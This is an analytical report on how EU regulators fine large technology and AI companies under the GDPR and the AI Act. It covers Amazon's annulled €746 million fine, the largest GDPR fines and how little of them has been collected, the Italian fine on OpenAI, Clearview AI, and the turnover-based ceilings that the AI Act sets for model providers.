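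Meta has not paid the fine. The Irish courts must confirm a fine before the regulator can collect it, and by September 2026 the regulator had received barely €20 million from all its fines, The Irish Times reports. If the case ends in May 2028 and Meta then pays in full without interest, the five-year delay will have cut the real cost to about €745 million at a 10% discount rate. That is about 17% of the 4% ceiling and below the lowest starting amount the EDPB had allowed.

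## Amazon's €746 million fine and how much GDPR money is collected

In July 2021 Luxembourg's data protection regulator, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million over its targeted advertising, the largest GDPR fine at the time. Amazon never paid it, and in March 2026 an appeals court annulled the fine, although the court agreed that the company had broken the law. Few of the other very large GDPR fines have been paid, and most are still in the courts.

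### The decision against Amazon

The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net complained to the French regulator about Amazon's advertising on 28 May 2018, three days after the GDPR took effect. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, led the case because Amazon has its European headquarters there. The CNPD opened an investigation in April 2019 and issued its decision 27 months later.

The main dispute was whether Amazon needed users' consent. The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, and consent is only one of several. Amazon relied instead on "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use data without asking if it has a legitimate purpose, it strictly needs the data for that purpose, and people's rights do not outweigh its interest. The CNPD concluded that Amazon's advertising failed this test. It also found that Amazon had told users too little and had not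 properly respected their rights to see, correct and delete their data.

Amazon's revenue in 2020 was $386.1 billion, or about €338 billion at that year's average exchange rate. The fine was 0.22% of that, or about 19 hours of revenue. The 4% ceiling was about €13.5 billion, so the record fine was less than 6% of the maximum.

The CNPD also ordered Amazon to change its practices and threatened a further penalty of €746,000 for each day it did not comply, according to 2B Advice's *Record fine against Amazon* (2025). Amazon appealed in October 2021, and in December a judge suspended the order. In March 2025 Luxembourg's Administrative Tribunal dismissed the appeal and upheld the fine. The CNPD (2025) noted that its decision would still have no effect while Amazon could appeal to a higher court. Amazon filed that appeal the next month.

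The suspension may have been worth more to Amazon than the €746 million fine. Daily penalties from the start of 2022 to the end of 2024 would have come to about €818 million. Amazon would probably have complied long before then, because daily penalties are meant to force compliance. Once the judge had suspended the order, Amazon could continue its practices during the appeal without incurring these penalties.

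### Why the court annulled the fine

On 12 March 2026, Luxembourg's Administrative Court, the country's highest court for such cases, agreed with the CNPD that Amazon had lacked a valid legal basis for its advertising. It upheld all the other findings except the one on users' right to object to the use of their data. The CNPD had first raised that as a separate violation in its final decision, so Amazon had never had the chance to answer it.

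PPC Land's *Why Amazon no longer has to pay its €746m GDPR fine* (2026) explains that the court annulled the fine because the CNPD had skipped two steps. One was to establish that Amazon had acted intentionally or negligently, as the Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *Deutsche Wohnen* requires. In 2021, the CNPD accepted that Amazon had not broken the law on purpose and had assessed its own compliance in good faith. It treated this as a reason for a lower fine and never asked whether Amazon had been negligent.

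The requirement technically applied to the CNPD's decision even though *Deutsche Wohnen* came more than two years later, because when the Court of Justice interprets an EU law, it explains what the law has meant since it took effect. The Luxembourg court also refused to assess negligence itself, because Amazon had a right to a decision on that question that it could then challenge in court.

The CNPD also had to consider whether to fine Amazon at all. Regulators can issue warnings, reprimands and orders as well as fines, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that they do not have to fine every violation. The CNPD had called fines "the rule" in its court filings. The judges found no sign that it had weighed the alternatives, even though Amazon had offered to cooperate and had already changed some of its practices.

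Both sides presented the judgment as a success. Amazon spokesperson Conor Sweeney said the court had "recognised our position" (Chronicle.lu, 2026). The CNPD (2026) replied that the court had endorsed its approach "almost in its entirety" and that its order had brought Amazon into compliance. The regulator is right about the violations, but Amazon no longer owes anything for them.

### A second attempt

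The CNPD can still impose a new fine. According to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026), the CNPD's president, Tine Larsen, said in August 2026 that it was preparing a new decision with the other EU regulators. It is working on the two steps it missed, and she thought it was too early to predict the date or the outcome.

Negligence is usually easy to show, but Amazon has a better defence than most companies. The CNPD must judge its conduct by the law and practice of the time, starting in April 2019. The Court of Justice did not rule until July 2023, in a case about Facebook, that a social network could not use legitimate interest to justify personalised advertising without consent. Amazon can also cite the CNPD's finding that the company acted in good faith.

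Showing that a new fine is proportionate may be even harder. Amazon now asks users for consent, so the fine could only punish past conduct. Punishing past conduct is still a good reason to impose a fine, as the German regulators argued in the Meta case.

A new decision would also raise the ceiling, because it would use more recent turnover. Amazon's revenue grew to $716.9 billion in 2025, so the 4% ceiling would be about €25 billion, up from €13.5 billion in 2021.

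### The ten largest fines

The table covers only GDPR fines and counts each decision separately. It excludes Italy's €805 million fine on Meta because the Italian regulator used a different privacy rule.

| Company | Authority and date | Fine | Breach | Share of prior-year turnover | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook) | Ireland, May 2023 | €1.2 billion | Data transfers to the US | 1.1% | Under appeal |
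| Uber | Netherlands, August 2026 | €825 million | Automated blocking of drivers | 1.85% | Under appeal |
| Amazon | Luxembourg, July 2021 | €746 million | Targeted advertising | 0.22% | Annulled, new decision pending |
| TikTok | Ireland, May 2025 | €530 million | Data transfers to China | About 0.4% | Challenged in court |
| Meta (Instagram) | Ireland, September 2022 | €405 million | Children's data | 0.41% | Challenged in court |
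| Google | Ireland, September 2026 | €403 million | Location data | 0.11% | Not yet payable |
| TikTok | Ireland, September 2023 | €345 million | Children's data | About 0.4% | Challenged in court |
| LinkedIn | Ireland, October 2024 | €310 million | Targeted advertising | 0.14% | Uncollected |
| Uber | Netherlands, August 2024 | €290 million | Data transfers to the US | 0.84% | Challenged by Uber |
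| Meta (Facebook) | Ireland, November 2022 | €265 million | Failure to prevent mass copying of user data | 0.27% | Uncollected |

The percentages are shares of the whole group's turnover, so LinkedIn's fine is compared with Microsoft's turnover. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, does not publish full accounts, so TikTok's two percentages rely on press reports of ByteDance's revenue. Rijo (2026) calculated the percentage for Uber's larger fine in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

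The ten fines total about €5.3 billion, but no company appears to have paid any of them in full. Ireland imposed seven of them, and each of those seven is more than ten times what Ireland has collected from all its GDPR fines combined. The court annulled Amazon's fine, and Dutch law suspends a fine while the company challenges it.

Even before appeals, the median of the fines was about 0.4% of turnover, a tenth of the highest share the GDPR allows. Only Meta's largest fine and Uber's exceeded 1%.

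Uber's €825 million fine is the largest relative to turnover, at 46% of the ceiling. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud, and permanently deactivated those of drivers with persistently low ratings. Drivers lost their income from Uber while blocked. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber told drivers too little about them. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber called the fine disproportionate and said its policies included human reviews.

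The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, filed the complaint behind the Uber fine on behalf of 171 drivers. According to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*, the group's complaint for almost the same number of drivers had already led to Uber's €290 million fine for data transfers. A small number of complainants can therefore expose a company to a very large fine, because the maximum depends on turnover, not on how many people complain.

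At the other extreme, Google's €403 million fine was the sixth-largest GDPR fine in euros but only 0.11% of Alphabet's turnover, or about ten hours of revenue. Uber's fine was about 17 times as large relative to turnover. The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026) reports that Google processed location data unlawfully and unfairly through three of its features, and that users may not have known it was using the data to influence them with ads.

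TikTok's €530 million fine consists of €485 million for sending European users' data to China without showing that Chinese law gave it equivalent protection, and €45 million for not explaining the transfers properly. The regulator also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers. The High Court put that order on hold in 2025 and later asked the regulator to reassess it, according to Mondaq's *Spotlight On The Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report* (2026). As in Meta's case, the order could have cost the company more than the fine, but it has had little effect so far.

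### How much regulators have collected

The law firm DLA Piper, which surveys GDPR fines every year, put the total imposed from May 2018 to January 2026 at about €7.1 billion, including about €1.2 billion in the final twelve months. The fines on Uber and Google have since added €1.2 billion. These figures count all fines imposed, whether or not they have been collected.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission had imposed €4.04 billion in fines by the end of 2025, more than half of the European total. The Irish Times reported in September 2026 that the Google fine had raised the commission's total to about €4.5 billion. The commission has received roughly €20 million, less than 0.5% of that amount.

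Ireland's fines and Luxembourg's fine on Amazon made up about €4.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in fines across Europe. Even if every other fined company had paid in full, authorities would have collected only about a third of the total. The real share must be lower, because other fines, including Uber's €290 million fine, were also still in dispute.

Irish law is a large part of the reason. A company has 28 days to appeal, and the regulator cannot collect while the appeal continues. In many of the largest Irish cases, the company can also separately challenge the EDPB's decision. Even if the company accepts the fine, the regulator must ask a court to confirm it before the money is due. The judge must confirm it unless there is a good reason not to, so this step is mostly a formality.

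Under these rules, a company that expects to lose can still gain by appealing. If it can earn 5% a year on its money and the fine carries no interest, delaying a €400 million fine by one year is worth €20 million, which is likely to exceed the legal fees. The appeal may also reduce or cancel the fine.

A country can avoid this problem by collecting fines before appeals are decided. In France, an appeal does not normally suspend a fine, so the company has to pay and then try to get its money back. The French courts can still reduce a fine that is too high. In December 2025 they cut a €32 million fine on Amazon's French warehouse company to €15 million, after considering whether the fine was necessary and whether the company had been negligent. If Ireland had the same rule, companies could still challenge their fines, but they would no longer earn money from a slow appeal.

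Critics put more of the blame on the regulators. When noyb published its analysis of enforcement in January 2025, its founder, Max Schrems, accused authorities of dragging out cases for years despite having all the powers they needed. The Irish regulator can reasonably answer that it does not control the courts and that fines remain uncollected because companies have challenged them.

Each explanation accounts for a different part of the delay. The rules on appeals explain why Google has not paid the fine of September 2026, but not why the decision took so long. The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026) notes that the complaints went back to 2018 and the inquiry opened in 2020. Some of that time was unavoidable, since the regulator has to hear the company and consult its counterparts in other countries. Still, more than six years is long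 for an inquiry into three features of one company, especially as the CNPD decided the Amazon case in just over two.

The Amazon case also shows the risk of deciding before the law is clear. If the CNPD had waited until 2024, it would have known that it had to assess negligence, and its fine might have been upheld. But regulators cannot wait for the Court of Justice to answer every question. They can reduce the risk by explaining why the company was at fault and why a milder measure would not be enough, even if no court has yet required such an explanation.

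### How often a case ends in a fine

Using official statistics for 2018 to 2023, noyb calculated that on average only 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities ended in a fine. The share ranged from 0.03% in the Netherlands to 6.84% in Slovakia, and was 0.26% in Ireland.

Some of the largest fines came from the countries that fine least often. Ireland accounts for more than half of the money, and the Netherlands imposed the second-largest fine. A regulator that fines in a low share of cases may be lenient, or it may spend its time on a few difficult investigations of very large companies. Authorities also count cases differently, so noyb's ranking of countries is less reliable than its overall finding that fines are rare.

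The chance that a company is fined for a serious violation could be well above or well below 1.3%. It could be higher because many complaints are unfounded or concern a minor dispute with one person. In Ireland in 2025, 42% of complaints were about people's requests to see their own data, and the regulator said these often grew out of another conflict, for example with an employer. Fining a company every time it answered such a request late would make little sense. The chance could be lower because many violations never become a case, since nobody outside the company knows about them.

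The figure may also fall even if regulators remain just as strict. The Irish regulator received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, partly because people now use AI tools to draft complaints. Mondaq lists four Irish fines for that year, and TikTok's made up more than 99% of the total. The other three were against public bodies: €550,000 for a government department, €125,000 for an education board and €98,000 for a university.

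### What the delay is worth

The delay that matters for deterrence runs from when a company decides to break the law to when it pays the fine. Uber had begun blocking drivers automatically by 2018 and received its fine in 2026. If its appeal takes until 2030, the delay will be at least twelve years.

The table shows what a €100 million fine is worth at the start of the violation if the company pays it later without interest. A large company might borrow at around 5% a year, while 10% is closer to the return its shareholders expect.

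| Years until payment | Value at a 5% discount rate | Value at a 10% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | €91 million | €83 million |
| 5 | €78 million | €62 million |
| 8 | €68 million | €47 million |
| 12 | €56 million | €32 million |

In 2018, a company that expected to pay €825 million in 2030 would have valued that payment at about €263 million using a 10% annual discount rate, or €459 million using a 5% rate.

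Delay before the decision also raises the maximum fine if the company is growing fast. If Ireland had fined Google in 2018, the maximum would have been 4% of Alphabet's 2017 revenue, or about $4.4 billion. By 2026 it was $16.1 billion, which is still about $7.5 billion when discounted to 2018 at 10% a year. Google benefited from the delay only because the regulator fined it less than 3% of the 2026 maximum.

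Once a fine is set, it no longer grows with the company. Amazon's €746 million fine equalled 19 hours of its 2020 revenue. By 2025, while the appeal was still pending, Amazon took in that much in about ten hours.

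## GDPR fines on OpenAI and Clearview AI

In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine on OpenAI over ChatGPT. A court in Rome annulled it in March 2026. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have also fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company with no office in the EU. Those fines total €90.5 million, and Clearview is not known to have paid any of them.

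### The fine on OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. The Garante opened an investigation and blocked ChatGPT in Italy ten days later. It then lifted the block on several conditions, including a media campaign telling Italians how OpenAI used their data. The final decision, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), divided the €15 million fine among three sets of breaches. The ceilings in the table are 4% or 2% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover of $1.03 billion (about €948.5 million).

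| Breach | Fine | Ceiling | Fine as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal basis identified before training began, poor privacy information, no age checks | €9 million | €37.9 million | 24% |
| Failure to carry out the media campaign properly | €5.68 million | €37.9 million | 15% |
| Failure to report the data breach to the Garante | €0.32 million | €19.0 million | 1.7% |

The Garante treated the breaches in the first row as linked conduct, so they share one ceiling. It treated the other two as separate infringements, which means it could in theory have fined OpenAI about €95 million in total. The actual fine was 1.58% of turnover, which is high by GDPR standards. Of the ten largest GDPR fines, only Uber's €825 million was a larger share of the company's turnover.

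More than a third of the fine was for OpenAI's handling of the information campaign the Garante had ordered. In May 2023 OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers and gave an interview to one of them, without first agreeing the content with the Garante as ordered. The 2024 decision therefore required a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. The campaign had to explain how OpenAI collected training data, including from people who had never used ChatGPT, and how people could object or have their data deleted.

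OpenAI argued that it had not been negligent, since it was a small research organisation that had never expected to run a major consumer service. The Garante replied that a company must comply before it starts using personal data, and that waiting until the product succeeded was negligent. The Garante therefore found OpenAI at fault, a finding that was missing from Luxembourg's decision against Amazon.

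### Italian revenue and worldwide turnover

OpenAI also objected that the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026). That implies revenue of a little over €750,000. The figure is so low partly because the main breaches lasted only from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 to the block on 30 March 2023, and OpenAI did not sell subscriptions until February 2023.

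If Italian revenue were the whole gain, a €15 million fine would satisfy Becker's condition as long as the chance of being fined was above about 5%. But OpenAI used the data to train models that it sold worldwide. The Garante concluded that the breaches had given the company a competitive advantage and financial benefits, but did not quantify them. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024. If training without a proper legal basis had contributed 0.1% of that, the gain would have been about ten times the fine.

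Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) questions the proportionality of OpenAI's fine for a different reason. The fine was almost as large as the €20 million Italy had imposed on Clearview for mass biometric surveillance. The comparison is less informative than it seems, because Clearview's fine was the legal maximum for a single infringement by a company of its size. The article also accepts that the breaches were hard to dispute.

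The ceiling was low because it was based on the previous year's turnover, and OpenAI's revenue grew from about $1 billion in 2023 to a reported $3.7 billion in 2024. A ceiling of 4% of 2023 revenue was therefore only about 1.1% of revenue in 2024, the year of the fine. In general, if revenue grows by a factor of g in a year, a ceiling of 4% of the previous year's revenue is 4%/g of the current year's.

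If the Garante had fined OpenAI in 2023, the ceiling would have been the fixed €20 million, because the company's 2022 revenue was far too small for the percentage to apply. In 2026, the ceiling for the same four months of conduct would be about $523 million, based on 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion.

### The block of ChatGPT

The emergency order of 30 March 2023 barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable there. On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. On 28 April OpenAI told the Garante that it had met seven of them, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day. In the 29 days since the block began, the company had:

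- published an explanation of how it used personal data for training;
- given European users a form for objecting to the use of their data or asking for its deletion;
- let users opt out of having their data used for training;
- started asking new users for their date of birth and turning away those under 13.

Some of these changes were modest. A child could enter a false date of birth, and OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct ChatGPT's false statements about people. But the block produced visible changes within a month. The fine came 19 months after the block, and OpenAI never paid it.

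A month offline in Italy probably cost OpenAI well under €1 million in lost sales, too little to explain how quickly it acted. Similar action elsewhere was a greater threat. Other European regulators were already looking at ChatGPT, and in mid-April the European Data Protection Board set up a task force on it. A block also costs more the longer it lasts, which gives the company a reason to fix the problem quickly, whereas delaying a fine makes it cheaper.

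OpenAI did less well on the two remaining conditions, which it was allowed to meet after ChatGPT was available again and the Garante had lost most of its leverage. One was the media campaign, and the other was a system for verifying users' ages, due by 30 September 2023. On 29 September OpenAI told the Garante that it had chosen an outside company, Yoti, to do the checks.

However, the block also cut off about 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, most of whom had nothing to do with the data breach. It worked partly because OpenAI cooperated and shut off access itself.

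### Why the Rome court annulled the fine

The Garante offered to settle for half the fine, €7.5 million, if OpenAI paid within 60 days. Leaving aside legal fees, delay and the campaign, a company should refuse such an offer if it thinks it has a better than even chance of overturning the fine. OpenAI went to court, and in March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full €15 million, which it did that May. The guarantee protected the state against non-payment without making OpenAI pay in advance.

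On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision, including the campaign, because the Garante was no longer the right authority to make it. The court relied on the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, which also made Ireland the lead regulator for Meta (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act against it. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the data breach, and Ireland's regulator recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024.

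The Garante had formally charged OpenAI 20 days before that recognition. It argued that it could still punish breaches that had already ended, and it sent Ireland only the issues that were continuing. The court disagreed and, following a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, held that an open case must move to the new lead authority unless the first authority has made a final decision. Otherwise, a court would have to examine the breaches in detail just to work out which regulator was competent.

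The rule is clear, but it lets a company under investigation change its regulator. The court made no finding about why OpenAI set up the subsidiary when it did (PPC Land, 2026). A fast-growing company had ordinary business reasons to open an office in Dublin, and other authorities with open cases had passed them to Ireland without objecting. But taking ten months to bring charges badly damaged the Garante's case.

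The court did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal, so it neither confirmed nor rejected the breaches. It released the guarantee, and OpenAI paid nothing. It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed to Italy's highest court. A notice from the Garante describes the decision as "temporarily removed" from its website.

Ireland's data protection regulator could now examine the same conduct, and the maximum fine would be more than twelve times what the Garante could have imposed. But the events date from early 2023, and Ireland has a poor record of collecting large fines.

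### Clearview AI

Clearview copied billions of photographs of faces from websites and social media without asking anyone. It sells a tool, mainly to American police, that takes a photo of a person and finds other pictures of the same face and the pages they came from. The European authorities concluded that it had no legal basis for collecting the pictures or turning them into biometric data.

| Authority | Date | Fine | Penalty for disobeying the order |
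|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | None announced |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | None announced |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | €5.2 million, imposed in 2023 |
| Netherlands | September 2024 (announced) | €30.5 million | Up to €5.1 million |

Turnover had almost no influence on these fines. Clearview was worth about $225 million in January 2024, and even if its annual revenue had been that high, 4% of it would have been only $9 million. The fixed ceiling of €20 million applied instead, and three of the four authorities imposed the full amount. The Dutch authority could exceed it because it penalised several infringements. Relative to the company's size, these are among the largest fines under the GDPR.

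Clearview maintains that EU law does not apply to it because it has no place of business or customers in the EU. The GDPR covers companies based elsewhere if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The dispute is therefore about monitoring. Clearview can argue that it only supplies a search engine and that any monitoring is done by its customers, foreign police forces. The authorities answer that a search result shows where a person has been, who they were with and what they have posted, and that Clearview keeps adding to this information.

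The closest judicial test comes from Britain, which kept nearly identical wording after leaving the EU. Its regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement agencies, but in October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that the law did apply and sent the case back. That ruling does not bind EU courts, but it makes Clearview's position look weak. The company did not formally object to the Dutch decision, so it lost the right to appeal.

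Even after winning the legal argument, a state can collect a fine only if there are assets it can seize, such as a bank account or payments due from local customers. Clearview has no known assets in the EU, and American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines. France's regulator ordered Clearview to stop collecting data in France and to delete what it had, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. When Clearview did not show that it had complied, France added €5.2 million to a debt it already had no practical way to collect.

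Authorities have therefore looked for people they can reach. In 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the country's police about €250,000 for using Clearview. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, it said it would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable, arguing that they knew of the violations and could have stopped them. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. Neither the Dutch plan nor the Austrian complaint is known to have led to a penalty yet. But a director who wants to travel to Europe may take a personal fine or a criminal case more seriously than a company without European assets takes a fine of €20 million.

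American plaintiffs got further because they could sue Clearview in its home country. Clearview lacked the cash to settle a class action brought largely under Illinois's biometric law, so it agreed to give the plaintiffs a 23% stake, worth about $52 million at the company's January 2024 valuation. A judge approved the settlement in 2025. The stake becomes more valuable if the company grows, unlike a fine set as a share of past turnover.

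OpenAI is much easier to reach than Clearview, since it has a European subsidiary and paying customers there.

### Decisions on other AI developers

The Garante has also fined two American companies whose chatbots act as companions or fictional characters. In April 2025 it fined Luka, the developer of Replika, €5 million for failings that included having no valid legal basis and no age checks. The Garante's press release, *AI*, mentions a pending court challenge and a new investigation into how Luka trained its model.

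On 3 July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies, the developer of Character.AI, €158,000, less than 1% of the fixed €20 million ceiling. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Character Technologies EUR 158'000* (2026), the breaches included poor privacy information, failure to assess risks properly and failure to appoint an EU representative. The list does not include lack of a legal basis, which may partly explain why the fine was about 1/32 of Luka's.

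Ireland has opened two inquiries into Grok, the chatbot built into X, but neither appears to have led to a decision. The first began in April 2025 to establish whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train the model, according to Engadget's *Ireland's privacy regulator is investigating X's use of public data*. The second began in February 2026, after users had used Grok to generate sexualised images of real people, including children (Fakti.bg's *Grok under investigation for sexual deepfakes*). SpaceX bought X's parent company that month, so the maximum fine would probably depend on the whole SpaceX group's turnover.

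Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has changed X's conduct without a fine, at least for a time. In 2024 it went to court to stop X from training Grok on European users' data without consent, and dropped the case within weeks when X agreed to permanent limits. In November 2026 X suspended training on third parties' personal data at the DPC's request, Gerke reports in *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training*. The DPC is also discussing AI agents and model training with several other large technology companies, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents*, published on 4 December 2026.

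## The EU AI Act's fine of up to 3% of turnover

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. By early December it had not fined anyone, but it was reportedly about to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. The maximum fine is based on the previous year's revenue, so for Anthropic it is currently less than a day's sales.

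### What the Commission can fine

The European Commission's *Article 101*, an official page with the text as amended in July 2026, gives the ceiling as €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine if the provider intentionally or negligently:

- broke the Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models;
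- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- failed to take a measure the Commission had requested, such as reducing a risk or withdrawing a model;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The first ground for a fine covers several kinds of duty. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and cyberattacks. The Act presumes a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

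All four grounds have the same ceiling, so the Commission can fine a company as much for a misleading answer as for the dangerous conduct it was asking about. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. Those amounts come from Article 99, where they apply to companies that misinform national authorities or the bodies that certify AI systems.

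Article 101 also lacks the GDPR's rule that linked breaches share one cap. If a company failed to assess a risk and then misled the Commission about it, the Commission could try to fine it up to 3% of turnover for each breach, and the company would argue that both were part of one infringement.

### The 7% ceiling in Article 99

Article 99 mainly covers AI systems, finished products such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool, while Article 101 covers the models inside them. The highest ceiling in Article 99 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, for practices the Act bans outright, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm. Most other breaches under Article 99 have the same ceiling as Article 101.

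Since 2 December 2026, the banned practices have included AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the subject's consent. When the Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over such images made with Grok, it had to use another law, the Digital Services Act. A similar case could now lead to a fine of up to 7% of turnover.

National authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises model providers, also oversees systems that run on a model from the same company or group, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office can therefore enforce both the model rules and the system rules against a developer that sells a chatbot running on its own model.

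Article 99 caps fines for small and medium-sized businesses at the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage. Article 101 has no such exception, so a startup that earned €5 million from a general-purpose model could be fined up to €15 million, three times its turnover, although the Commission would have to keep any actual fine proportionate.

### From a first request to a fine

The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. A case would normally go like this:

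1. The Commission collects evidence. It can demand documents and evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts. It can ask for all the access that the provider's own employees have, including to source code and model weights.
2. It opens proceedings with a view to a fine.
3. It sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It can read the documents that the findings mention, without other parties' business secrets, but generally only its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the full file.
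4. It imposes a fine or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if, for example, the company gave it false information.

A case can also end in a deal. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often change their behaviour to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law. A deal would take effect sooner than a fine, but the company would pay no fine for what it had already done.

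When it sets the fine, the Commission must consider the infringement and any commitments the company made during a case or under the code of practice, a voluntary set of rules for meeting the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have signed the code, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed it.

Unlike the GDPR, Article 101 does not list the company's gain among the factors for setting a fine. The Commission can still consider it, because the fine has to be dissuasive. The implementing regulation also sets no starting percentage, so a company has even less basis for predicting its fine than under the GDPR guidelines.

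The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends before the Court of Justice. If a breach ended on 1 September 2026 and the Commission requested information on 6 November 2026, it would have until 6 November 2031 to impose a fine. Further requests could extend this to September 2036. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes similar draft rules from October 2026, which appear to cover AI systems.

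Article 101 requires the Commission to find fault before it fines a company, so EU judges hearing a challenge will not have to infer that requirement, as the Court of Justice did for the GDPR in *Deutsche Wohnen*. The Commission is therefore unlikely to repeat the mistake of Luxembourg's regulator, which lost its fine on Amazon because it had not assessed fault.

Collection should also work better than in Ireland. An appeal to the EU courts does not suspend a Commission fine, so the company normally has to pay provisionally or provide a financial guarantee. If it chooses the guarantee and loses, it owes interest. A company may still appeal because it thinks it can win, but it gains much less from a slow case.

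### The ceiling for four companies

Three percent of €500 million is €15 million, so the percentage sets the ceiling for any provider with a larger turnover. Article 99's 7% ceiling also exceeds its fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. The table uses 2025 revenue, converted at that year's average rate of about $1.13 to the euro.

| Company | Turnover, 2025 | Ceiling under Article 101 | Ceiling for a prohibited practice |
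|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Probably under €500 million | €15 million | €35 million |
| Anthropic | €4.1 billion | €122 million | €284 million |
| OpenAI | €11.6 billion | €347 million | €810 million |
| Alphabet | €356 billion | €10.7 billion | €25 billion |

Mistral, a French developer, is the least certain entry. Press reports in early 2026 put its annual revenue run rate at around $400 million after a year of very fast growth, so its 2025 turnover was almost certainly below €500 million. If it was €200 million, the €15 million ceiling would equal 7.5% of turnover, compared with 3% for Alphabet.

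Alphabet's maximum fine is 88 times Anthropic's, although investors value Alphabet at less than twice as much. Alphabet's revenue comes mostly from advertising and other businesses that are much older than its AI models, but all of it counts if the Commission can use the turnover of the whole group. Two companies could release equally dangerous models and face very different maximum fines because one also earns revenue from a search engine.

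### The effect of using last year's revenue

Three percent of a year's revenue is about eleven days of sales, and Alphabet would take in its maximum fine in roughly that time. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in the equivalent of its maximum fine in less than four days, and Anthropic did so in 18 hours. The table shows how Anthropic's maximum fine changed as its revenue multiplied. The first row is only an illustration, because the Commission had no power to fine Anthropic in 2025.

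| Year of the decision | Turnover that counts | Ceiling | Ceiling as a share of revenue in the year of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $386 million (2024) | €15 million, about $17 million | 0.4% |
| 2026 | $4.585 billion (2025) | $138 million | Under 0.5%, counting only the first nine months |
| 2027 | At least $33.1 billion (first nine months of 2026) | At least $993 million | Not yet known |

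If Anthropic's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third quarter's, its turnover for the year will be $49.9 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion. A fine imposed in the first week of January 2027 could then be almost eleven times as large as one imposed a week earlier. The company's conduct, its wealth and the harm it had caused would be practically the same on both dates.

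This calculation assumes that the "preceding financial year" means the year before the decision, which is how GDPR regulators read the same phrase. Article 101 does not specify this, so a company could argue for the year before the infringement, which would fix the maximum fine permanently. Anthropic's maximum for a breach in 2026 would then stay at $138 million even if the Commission did not decide until 2029. That reading has little support in EU practice, but arguing for it would be worth the legal fees for a company growing this fast.

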